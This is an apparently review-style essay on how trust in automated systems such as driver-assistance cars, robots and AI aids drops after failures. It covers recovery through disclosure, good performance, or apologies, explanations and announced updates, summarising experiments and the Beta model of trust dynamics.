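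The expectation argument doesn't easily explain why the drivers with the idealised description kept losing trust on the second and third drives. They knew about the problems after the first drive and watched for them, so surprise at the moment of failure can't be the whole explanation. They may have felt misled by the description, or needed several encounters to give up a flattering picture of the system. Their steady decline also differs from the quick recovery that Kraus and colleagues found, probably because one malfunction followed by faultless driving is easier to forgive than a limit that returns on every trip.

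Problems that drivers read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental model, their picture of what the system can and can't do. By the second drive, the group with the overcritical description was already paying less attention in the relevant situations. The forgetting was harmless in that experiment because the problems did not exist.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), followed fifteen novice users of adaptive cruise control in ordinary traffic. The drivers read about the system in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust rose fastest at the beginning, levelled off after the fifth drive (about 185 km, or three and a half hours) and never dropped. But these drivers, too, tended to forget limits they had not encountered, even though the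 system really had them.

An owner who reads in June about the problem of low sun may forget the warning during an overcast autumn. A miss on the first bright evening in November would then surprise her as much as if she had never read it. The thesis recommends periodic reminders on the car's display. A reminder shown when the sun is low would be even better, if the car could recognise the condition.

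### Practising before the first drive

Another weakness of manuals is that few owners read them thoroughly. A dealer or car rental office could instead let customers practise. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, studied 84 people who had little or no familiarity with such cars. One group received no preparation. The other three took a tour of about an hour, which explained what the car could and couldn't do and covered several situations in which the driver has to take over. One of these groups watched the tour as a video, and the other two practised in virtual reality, one with a game controller and one with a steering wheel and pedals.

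Everyone then drove a simulator in three blocks. In each block, the car prompted them to take over within ten seconds on two occasions, once because a stopped car was blocking the lane and once because they were approaching their exit. They completed the TIAS after each block.

| Preparation | Score on a knowledge test | Time to take over at the first blocked lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.6 seconds |
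| Video | 46% | 3.7 seconds |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 63% | 2.9 seconds |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.8 seconds |

At the first blocked lane, drivers with no preparation took 1.8 seconds longer to take over than those who had practised with a wheel and pedals. A car at 100 km/h travels 50 metres in that time. After that first take-over, the groups no longer differed in how quickly they responded. Drivers learn from experience even without preparation, but they then have to learn during their first real take-over, when a slow response is dangerous.

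Trust followed a similar pattern. After the first block it averaged 3.7 among people with no preparation and 4.1 among those who had watched the video, and both groups clearly trusted the car more by the third block (5.2 and 5.4). People who had practised in virtual reality trusted it more than the unprepared group and stayed at about the same level throughout. By the end, no groups differed significantly. The video improved people's knowledge and their first reaction, but Ebnali and colleagues found no reliable effect on trust compared with no preparation. Watching somebody else take over may work less well than practising it.

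The experiment is consistent with the expectation argument but doesn't test it directly. Participants didn't rate their trust between the tour and the first take-over, so the practice may have protected trust from a drop, or it may just have raised trust to begin with, since an hour of practice includes a lot of successful automated driving as well as take-overs. Ebnali and colleagues describe the stable ratings as better calibrated, but trust can be stable without matching how reliable the system is. They also point out that three blocks of closely spaced take-over requests led people to expect trouble, which they wouldn't do on an ordinary commute.

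### Knowing why a system fails can raise trust too far

A smaller loss of trust is good only if the system deserves the trust, but in all of this evidence it counts as good regardless. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who were given that explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

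This is a serious objection to disclosure. When users learn the reason for an error, they may see the error as understandable and conclude that it was also unimportant. Suppose one aid misses 5% of soldiers and another misses 45%, both because of shadows. "Shadows can confuse the aid" is true of both, so it can't help anyone decide which one to rely on. In Lee and See's terms, the statement describes the aid's process, but users treat it as good news about the aid's performance.

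The objection also applies to the results from Kraus and colleagues, in which informed drivers hardly lost any trust when the car malfunctioned. Perhaps they should have lost more, since a car that has to make an emergency stop in the middle of a 23-mile drive is not very reliable. The researchers didn't ask anyone to estimate how often the car would malfunction, so we can't calculate calibration error. Trust could have stayed high because drivers were well calibrated or because the advance information excused the malfunction.

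The best reply is that disclosure must cover when the system fails as well as why. For example, "In low sun, the car misses about one pedestrian in ten" gives the owner a condition she can recognise and a rate she can act on. This should lower her trust at dusk, whereas a reason alone, such as "Glare can wash out the camera's picture", might raise it. The cruise control experiment supports this reply, since the correctly informed drivers turned to the road in situations the system might not handle, rather than only thinking better of the system.

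Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) provide some further support in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*. They examined how users and non-users of adaptive cruise control reacted when it failed. Users' understanding of the system influenced their reaction, but their trust in it had no effect. If that holds more widely, a manufacturer should judge a disclosure mainly by whether owners can say afterwards when the car will fail, and only secondarily by how it affects their trust.

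None of the driving experiments gave one group only the reasons for a failure and another only the conditions, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Knowing the conditions also helps only if the driver can see them coming, as she can with low sun but not with a slightly misaligned camera. And a manufacturer can disclose only the weaknesses it has found. An owner who is given a careful list may assume it is complete, and a failure missing from it could then surprise her more than if she had been given no list.

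### Owners who have already lost trust

The drivers in these experiments learned about the car's limits from written descriptions, a manual, videos or practice. None of them saw a counterfactual failure example, in which a scene that the car handled well is changed until the car fails. The practice malfunction in the experiments by Kraus and colleagues comes closest, but there the car announced the problem and stopped safely. Watching a car fail without warning is more alarming. It might correct overtrust better than a sentence in a manual, and people might remember it longer, but it might also frighten them off the system altogether. Experiments with failure examples address some of these possibilities, mostly in tasks other than driving.

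The timing is different too. In every driving experiment that varied what people knew, they received the information before the main drive, when the car had not yet given them a reason to doubt it. The owner has already seen her car fail to detect a pedestrian. Disclosure could still prepare her for the next failure. It could also persuade her that the first one had to do with the light, which would restore her trust in the car at noon. But she may not believe an explanation that comes after a failure, from a company with an obvious interest in making excuses.

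## The case for letting good performance restore trust

The owner in the low-sun example can watch how the car behaves instead of relying on what the manufacturer tells her. If it brakes for the next pedestrian and for the fifty after that, she has evidence that it works. On this view, people learn about a system from what it does, so the way to restore trust after a failure is to let the system work well for a long time.

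Reliable operation is also harder to fake than an apology. A company can apologise for any system, but a bad one will sooner or later fail again. If users respond to performance, only systems that deserve trust will regain it. Showing users past failures could interfere with this. For example, if the manufacturer has fixed the low-sun problem, a replay of an old miss shows software that the car no longer runs, and an owner who counts it against the car will trust the car too little for longer.

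The argument holds only if trust recovers when a system works well and people react to failures strongly enough for extra ones to do harm.

### Faults in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked trust before, during and after failures in an experiment described by Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic control or operate by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a fault stopped a pump from responding accurately.

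Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, in which trust after one trial depends on trust after the previous trial, on how well the plant performed, and on whether a fault occurred. In simplified form:

trust now = a × trust before + b × plant output − c × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not, and a lies between 0 and 1. In a model like this, each good trial multiplies the remaining loss of trust by a, so an old fault eventually stops mattering. For example, if a is 0.6 (an invented figure) and a fault leaves trust 2 points below its usual level, the shortfall is 1.2 points after one good trial, 0.7 after two and less than 0.2 after five.

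Lee's 1992 dissertation on the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that the effects of faults were spread over several trials. Some faults were brief, but when a fault continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then gradually recovered while the pump was still faulty, according to *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review by Lewis, Sycara and Walker.

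The view that good performance restores trust doesn't easily explain that recovery, because the pump was still performing poorly. Perhaps the operators had learned what the fault did and could work around it. Lewis and colleagues cite other research in which faults that people knew about beforehand did not necessarily lower trust, and they suggest that predictability may matter as much as reliability. An operator who knows that a pump runs slow can set it higher. A driver's trust rating might rise in the same way merely because she has got used to her car's misses, although she gains nothing from being used to them.

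Small faults had little effect on trust, while large ones lowered it and slowed its recovery. In related work that Lewis and colleagues describe, distrust spread from a faulty function to others that the same subsystem controlled, but not to independent subsystems. Similarly, the owner might begin to doubt her car's lane-keeping, which may use the same cameras, but still trust its parking brake.

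Lee found that operators' use of the automatic controls depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. Together with each person's own bias towards manual or automatic control, these explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use. This complicates recovery for the owner, who braked in time when the car did not. She may now trust the car less and her own reactions more, and a run of good stops by the car would reverse only her loss of trust in it.

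### Leaving a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's errors. In five studies, participants watched a statistical model, a human, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

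A driver with the same aversion might switch off a system that misses fewer pedestrians than she does. She would have good reason to avoid seeing more examples of its failures, because they could only strengthen a reaction that was already too strong.

But these participants had also seen the model perform well, and some who saw it outperform the human still chose not to use it. A better record was not enough to keep their trust once it included visible errors. A defender of the performance view can reply that they saw a limited set of forecasts before choosing, and that nobody followed up to see whether a longer record would have restored their trust.

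Yang and colleagues measured the reaction to single errors more closely. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, they answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after every trial.

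A wrong recommendation lowered trust by between 3.7 and 5.0 points on average, and a correct one raised it by between 1.2 and 1.9. It therefore took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one. The amounts depended on what else happened in the trial:

- When people had first answered correctly, a wrong recommendation cost 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and 3.7 if they ended up with the right one.
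- When people ended up with the right answer, a correct recommendation added 1.9 points if they had been wrong at first and 1.2 if they had been right all along.

If drivers react similarly, the owner lost less trust in the car because she braked quickly and nobody was hurt. But most of the car's good stops will do little to rebuild her trust, since they are for pedestrians she has already seen and would have braked for anyway. Her trust would recover most if the car stopped for somebody she had missed, but an attentive driver seldom misses anyone.

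### The Beta model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that makes such trade-offs easy to calculate. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent a person's initial attitude toward the system. The name comes from the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. α and β determine the curve's shape, and the formula above gives its mean.

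Suppose the owner starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so her trust is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. A success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 5, so one miss raises β to 7 and lowers her trust to 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53. The table shows how her trust changes over a run of successes after that miss. Recovery share is again the percentage of the lost trust that has come back.

| Successes since the miss | α | β | Trust | Recovery share |
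|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 0.53 | 0% |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 0.65 | 44% |
| 10 | 18 | 7 | 0.72 | 70% |
| 15 | 23 | 7 | 0.77 | 88% |
| 20 | 28 | 7 | 0.80 | 100% |

The first five successes restore almost half of the lost trust, and the last five restore only an eighth. Recovery would therefore look quick in an experiment that stopped after five successes and slow in one that continued until trust had fully recovered.

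The number of successes that a full recovery takes follows from the formula. If T is trust before the failure:

successes needed = (failure weight ÷ success weight) × T ÷ (1 − T)

At T = 0.80 this is 5 × 4 = 20 successes. At 0.95 it is 95, and at 0.50 it is only 5, so the people who trusted a system most need the longest run of successes to regain their earlier trust. More experience with the system makes the drop in trust smaller but doesn't shorten the run. An owner with α = 80 and β = 20 also starts at 0.80 and falls only to 0.76 after a miss, but she still needs 20 successes to return to 0.80.

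The same arithmetic is the performance view's best argument against showing failures after a fix. If the owner counted a failure example like a real miss, she would need another 20 successes to make up for each one. Three examples on top of the original miss would raise the total from 20 to 80. But nobody has estimated how much weight people give to failure examples. Someone who understands that a clip shows old software, or a condition she rarely meets, might give it hardly any weight.

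### Does it take a bias to explain the drop?

Failures can move trust more than successes even when both have the same weight. If a success and a failure each have a weight of 1, the owner's trust of 8 ÷ 10 (0.80) rises to 9 ÷ 11 (0.82) after a success and falls to 8 ÷ 11 (0.73) after a failure. The failure moves her trust four times as far because she expected a success.

A sharp drop in trust after a failure may be a sensible response rather than an overreaction. In the picture experiment, trust at the end averaged about 71 out of 100. At that level, the Beta model, with successes and failures weighted equally, requires about 2.4 successes to make up for a failure, and people in the experiment needed roughly three. Most of the difference between their reactions to failures and successes could therefore come from trust that was already high, with a bias against errors explaining only a little.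 The comparison is rough because trust changed over the 40 trials.

The weights also determine where trust ends up. If a system's reliability r never changes, trust in the Beta model eventually settles at:

(r × success weight) ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With equal weights, this is r. With the weights of 1 and 5 from the example, trust settles at 0.95 for a system that is 99% reliable and at 0.64 for one that is 90% reliable. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, a person who gives failures extra weight will undertrust the system however long she watches it. The two claims behind the performance view are therefore in tension. The more people overreact to failures, the more reason there is not to show them extra ones, but the less likely good performance alone is to raise trust in the system to the level its reliability warrants.

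### How well the model describes people

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones looked for threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and the participants rated their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model.

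Guo and Yang attribute much of the improvement to the way trust steadies over time. In the time-series model, a fault lowers trust as much on trial 90 as on trial 5, whereas in the Beta model it lowers trust less for someone with a longer history. Most participants' ratings did change a lot at first and then steady. However, the effect of an old failure fades in the time-series model, while in the Beta model it stays in β permanently and later successes only dilute it.

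Some people did not fit this pattern. A few reported very low trust almost throughout, and others' trust swung up and down. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same groups among 130 people who worked with a threat detector that was 62% to 70% reliable.

| Group | People | Average weight of a success | Average weight of a failure |
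|---|---|---|---|
| Updated much as the model predicts | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Stayed distrustful ("disbelievers") | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Swung widely ("oscillators") | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The largest group, 70% of participants, gave failures slightly less weight than successes and so showed no sign of penalizing errors especially heavily. For the disbelievers, one failure counted as much as about 15 successes. If drivers divide in the same way, relying on good performance to restore trust should work well for most of them but hardly at all for about one in five.

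The disbelievers checked the detector's advice themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group. The extra checking did not make them significantly better at finding threats, and it took time from a second task, so their total score was lower (963 points against 1,082). They had also expected less of the technology before they started, which suggests that some of their distrust had little to do with what the detector did.

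### What the Beta model leaves out

One of the simplifications Guo and Yang list is that their model treats the system's ability as constant. The model therefore can't account for a fix. After a software update, the old misses still count at full weight in β, although they are evidence about the car as it was before the update. An owner who believed in the update could reasonably start a new tally, while one who didn't would keep the old one, and the model can't predict which an owner will do.

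Every result in the model is also either a success or a failure, and the user learns of it at once. A miss that injures somebody has the same weight as one the driver catches, although people in the picture experiment reacted differently to errors with good and bad outcomes. The 100 trials took about an hour, so we can learn little from them about trust over months.

The model also keeps a single tally for all conditions, which is a problem for the owner. Only one in twenty of her crossings happens in low sun, so if the car works well at the next 20, about 19 of them will be in ordinary light. Her trust will be back at 0.80, but she will have learned almost nothing about whether the car brakes reliably in low sun. If she kept a separate tally for low sun, she would need 20 good stops in those conditions, which would take about 400 crossings. Even that would be weak evidence, because a car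 that still misses one in ten pedestrians in low sun has about a 12% chance of braking for 20 in a row.

Good performance is reliable evidence only about the conditions in which it happens. Most uneventful drives happen in easy conditions, so an owner who lets them restore her general trust may end up trusting the car too much again, as she did before it failed.

### Ratings that rebounded

The speed at which trust returns varies across experiments that recorded it after every failure. It recovered fastest in driving experiments. In Kraus et al.'s study, trust was back to about its old level one manoeuvre after an announced malfunction. Ayoub et al. also found that trust recovered quickly in their experiment with videos of an automated car.

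The students saw a single failure between two successful clips well over 200 times. Ratings fell after the failure and rose again after the next good clip. Even after ten failures in a row, one or two good clips raised ratings considerably. Students who watched ten failures and then the most accurate car gave an average rating of 1.8 out of 7 for the failures and 3.9 after the next clip. Their ratings took until about the fourth clip to settle, compared with the second for students who had started with ten successes.

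Some of this rebound may not be recovered trust. The questions were about the situation the students had just watched, so a clip in which the car drove well should get a good rating whatever happened in the previous one. The failure clips also usually included fog or snow, which gave viewers a reason to blame the weather for the failure.

### Bets that stayed low

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found much slower recovery. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned whether it was. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

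The AI's confidence was normally a good clue to whether it was right. It answered about 70% of questions correctly, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only questions like these. Another saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more normal questions. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with about 7 in the first, and the gap lasted to the end. Correct answers with very low confidence damaged trust less than wrong answers with high confidence.

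Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
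| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they bet 1.5 cents less per question. Someone who is right nine times out of ten gains by betting more, so their caution cost them money. They still trusted the system too little, even though they had seen it perform well and had learned from it.

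The bets don't purely measure trust in the AI's answers, because a participant who trusted the AI's low confidence in an answer would bet 10 cents that it was wrong. The five errors damaged participants' trust in the confidence figure, or in their own ability to read it. The experiment was also short, averaging under seven minutes, and 45 questions in that time may restore less trust than 45 drives over a month.

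Errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other. In a version that mixed mathematics and trivia, confident errors lowered bets by 0.94 cents in the subject where they occurred and by 0.53 cents in the other. A driver who reacted like this would trust her car less at noon after it missed something at dusk, and would need to see it perform well in both conditions before her trust recovered.

### Tailgating with and without a warning

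In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who each took four five-minute drives in a simulated Level 3 car. The car followed the vehicle in front at a safe distance, then started to tailgate it at a random moment. In two of the drives, a message told the driver to brake when the gap became dangerous, while in the other two the driver had to notice the failure without a warning. Traffic was light in half the drives and heavy in the rest.

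After each drive, people rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy they found it. The average rating was 4.66 out of 7 with a warning and 3.90 without one. Warnings affected ratings more than traffic did, and they made the biggest difference on quiet roads (4.96 with a warning, 3.89 without). Part of the effect may come from the question about understanding, because a message about braking makes a car easier to understand even if it doesn't make the car more trustworthy.

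Trust fell sharply over the whole session. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle dropped from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards, and the share who thought automated driving was safer than manual driving dropped from 58% to 24%. These questions were about automated vehicles in general, so four bad drives in one simulator lowered people's opinion of the technology as a whole.

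All four drives contained a failure, so we can't tell from this experiment whether good performance would have restored trust. The drop in trust also wasn't clearly an overreaction, because a car that tailgates on every short trip is a bad car, and people who trusted it less judged it correctly.

### Why some failures last longer

Trust may have recovered at different rates because people had different amounts to lose. The students watching videos risked nothing, and their ratings recovered, while participants in the betting experiment could lose money and stayed cautious. Lewis and colleagues also report that after trust has fallen, people take longer to start using automation again when the risk is high. But the betting experiment involved tiny sums, and the drivers studied by Kraus et al. regained trust at once even though they could lose all their points in a game. Higher stakes probably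 slow people's return to using a system, but they don't explain the whole difference.

Participants learned after every question whether the AI had been right, so a second explanation, that users couldn't see how accurate the system had become, can't be why bets stayed low. Visible accuracy does affect how much people use a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work with a generative AI that drew diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so users apparently responded more to how often the AI failed than to which tasks it failed at. The experiment varied the error rate between people, so it supports the idea that users learn from performance but doesn't test whether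 they come back after an improvement.

Whether a failure came with warning signs fits the pattern better. In the videos there was usually fog or snow, and in the experiments by Kraus et al. the car announced the malfunction itself, so people could keep trusting the system when those signs were absent. In the betting experiment the AI's confidence was supposed to be the sign, but it was misleading for five questions, which gave participants reason to doubt every confident answer afterwards. The tailgating study also fits this explanation, since a car that tailgated silently lost more trust than one that gave a warning. If this is right, an owner who doesn't know what caused the low-sun miss should regain trust slowly, because nothing on the dashboard distinguished that crossing from the ones where the car braked. No experiment has varied the warning signs and then followed recovery over a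 long faultless period, so this remains a conjecture.

How researchers measured trust may explain some of the remaining differences in how quickly it recovered. All the quick recoveries were in trust ratings. When researchers measured behavior, by asking people whether they would take over or how much they would bet, earlier failures had a longer effect. A car owner might say in a survey after a week that she trusts her car again, but still keep her foot over the brake for months.

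For good performance to restore trust, people also have to keep using the system. Participants in these experiments saw the next trial whether they trusted the system or not. Even the disbelievers, who checked most of the detector's advice, learned after each trial whether it had been right. An owner who switches the feature off after a miss doesn't get this feedback, so her α stops growing, and the car could become far more reliable without her finding out.

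## The case for repairing trust with words and fixes

An owner who has switched off her car's pedestrian braking will not see it perform well, but the manufacturer can still send her a message to apologize, explain that glare washed out the camera's picture, or say that new software has solved the problem. Esterwood and Robert's *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* lists four strategies that people use on each other and that researchers have tried with robots: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Announcing a fix is a fifth strategy.

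The argument for explaining a failure and its repair is that people judge a failure by its cause and by what will change, and performance may reveal neither. If a self-driving car failed to detect a pedestrian because of a smeared lens that a mechanic has since cleaned, the failure is poor evidence of how the car will perform in future. If the camera can't cope with glare, the car will probably miss other pedestrians. The driver can't tell the two failures apart by watching the car, even if it later stops correctly many times. She could learn more from one accurate sentence about the cause and the repair than from months of driving.

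Good performance may also fail to repair some of the damage. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), a paper on online health consultations, argues that trust is harder to repair than to build, because a failure not only lowers expectations but also leaves negative emotions and a fear of further harm. Fifty uneventful crossings might correct the owner's expectations without making her feel that anyone took the miss seriously.

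### Five messages

| Message | Example | How it should restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | Regret improves the user's view of the machine |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | The blame moves elsewhere |
| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." | The user learns the cause and can judge whether it will recur |
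| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | The user expects better behaviour in future |
| Announced update | The AI now runs on an improved model | The user learns that something has already changed |

The lines about boxes come from a warehouse experiment in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023). The explanation comes from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025). The update paraphrases a strategy that *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) added to apology, denial and promise.

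Real messages tend to mix these. According to *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, a full apology can have six parts: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. One of the longer explanations in the delivery study gives a smudge on the robot's cameras as the cause and adds the fix, that a staff member has cleaned the lens. A message that one researcher calls an apology may therefore include what another calls an explanation or a promise, which makes results hard to compare.

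An apology also seems to require someone who can feel sorry. In the warehouse experiment, 400 people checked boxes that a robot brought them. For most of them, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten deliveries, then apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or stayed silent. Esterwood and Robert had predicted that repairs would work better on people who believed the robot had feelings or intentions, and they concluded that such beliefs matter for apologies and denials. The owner might take an apology from the manufacturer more seriously than one from the car, because the manufacturer's staff can feel regret and change the product.

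### Mistakes and choices

Research on trust between people separates failures of competence, where someone was unable to do the right thing, from failures of integrity, where they were unwilling. *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) describes a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues. People watched videos of a job applicant whose references had accused them of filing an incorrect tax return, through either incompetence or dishonesty. Apologies repaired trust better than denials when the charge was incompetence, and denials worked better when it was dishonesty. One likely reason is that apologizing means admitting guilt. That confirms people's fears if the charge is dishonesty, but a person can fix a lack of skill.

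Quinn then tested both responses with an automated aid. Seventy-four students played taxi drivers who used the aid to choose customers, and it failed in one trial out of five. Each error message presented the failure as one of competence or integrity, and included either an apology or a denial of responsibility. Apologies again worked better after competence failures than after integrity failures. After denials, trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure, so the study did not support the advice to deny integrity failures.

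Other experiments suggest that denial can do harm. In *I don't believe you* (2019), the 82 participants were significantly more likely to retaliate against a robot that denied a failure of integrity. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation after both kinds of failure. Viewers of the job applicant couldn't check the accusation, so a denial might have been true, whereas someone who has just watched a robot pick the wrong box knows that a denial is false.

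How well an explanation repairs trust depends on the cause it gives for the failure. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared explanations that attributed a partner's failure to an error with explanations that attributed it to a choice. The error explanation repaired people's belief in their partner's ability, benevolence (whether it means well) and integrity, while the choice explanation repaired only their belief in its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

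The low-sun miss would be more than a failure of competence if the manufacturer had found the weakness in its own tests and sold the car without mentioning it, or had made the brakes less sensitive so that the car would not stop for shadows. A full explanation would then reveal that the company had made a choice, and the owner might understand the car better but think less of the company. A software update would help only with the owner's trust in the car.

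### Small effects, and smaller ones after repeated failures

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which statistically combines the results of 22 earlier studies of robots, with 3,763 participants in total. The meta-analysis compares each repair strategy with no repair, so the estimated effect of an apology excludes any recovery that would have happened without it.

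Apologies and explanations did best, but the overall effect was small. It was statistically significant, but even a very small effect can be with thousands of participants, and Esterwood told Hindi that it was "so small that it's not practically meaningful". A manufacturer can therefore expect little from a well-worded message alone. But the average could still include messages that work well in some situations and fail in others, and the meta-analysis did find that the strategies differ in effectiveness.

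Verbal repairs do badly, for example, when a system fails repeatedly. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The experiment had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to the university's account, *Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023). None of the four strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, and none restored people's belief in its ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore belief in its benevolence, all to about the same degree, and denials were consistently the least effective. So people could believe that the robot meant well and still doubt its ability, which is what matters in a system that has to brake for pedestrians.

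Robert suggested in the university's account that three failures may be a limit beyond which trust can't fully recover. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the robot made three mistakes in total. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the failures may have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. Participants also had good reason to stop believing a robot that kept apologising and making mistakes.

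People whose trust most needs repair may respond less to words than others do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a small laboratory study with students, a robot combined apologies with facial expressions. Participants felt better about the interaction afterwards, but their belief in the robot's reliability recovered only partly. Optimistic participants accepted single errors as normal and were largely indifferent to the apology, while pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct its mistake. If drivers are similar, pessimistic drivers will need more than an apology, which optimistic drivers don't need at all.

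Offering people more than words may help. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective response to repeated violations and increased both trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation makes up for a loss but doesn't make the next failure less likely, so it is better suited to a botched delivery than to a failure to detect a pedestrian.

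### The same AI with and without an announced update

The best evidence for this approach comes from Pareek and colleagues, who tested an announced fix alongside three of the usual messages. They had 300 people work with a simulated AI that named pictures, half of shapes and half of animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, so people could see at once when the AI was wrong. Others showed shapes invented for the experiment, with names like "Pyrangle", or obscure animals like the markhor. On these, people judged the AI's answers correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing, and nobody told them whether they had been right.

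The experiment had three phases of ten pictures each. The AI was 80% accurate in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. After each phase, people rated their trust on a 12-item questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7. The second phase lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Before the third phase, one group in each task read an apology, one a denial, one a promise and one a notice that the AI's model had been updated. A fifth group got no message. Each group had 30 people per task.

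The table shows how much higher or lower each group's final trust was than that of people who got no message, after adjusting for earlier trust. The figures for apology, promise and denial follow from the differences that Pareek and colleagues report between pairs of groups.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
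| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The AI was equally accurate in all five groups, so accuracy can't explain why some groups trusted it more. The update announcement itself raised trust by about as much as the whole bad phase had lowered it. People who read it ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although the AI was no more accurate than it had been then. People who got no message regained part of their trust as the AI improved. After a denial, trust stayed near its lowest level.

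The apology came second, but it clearly beat only the denial. Its advantage over no message was within the range expected by chance, which fits the small average effect in the meta-analysis. The update was the only message that clearly did better than no message.

An update and a promise both concern the future, but some participants thought a machine's promise was insincere or would not lead to any improvement, and one assumed that the AI "was doing its best already". An update is a change that has already happened. It also suggests why the AI failed, because if a new model solves the problem, the old one was presumably at fault. One participant no longer suspected the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose. In terms of the Beta model, which keeps a running tally of successes and failures, the announcement seems to have persuaded many people to start a new tally.

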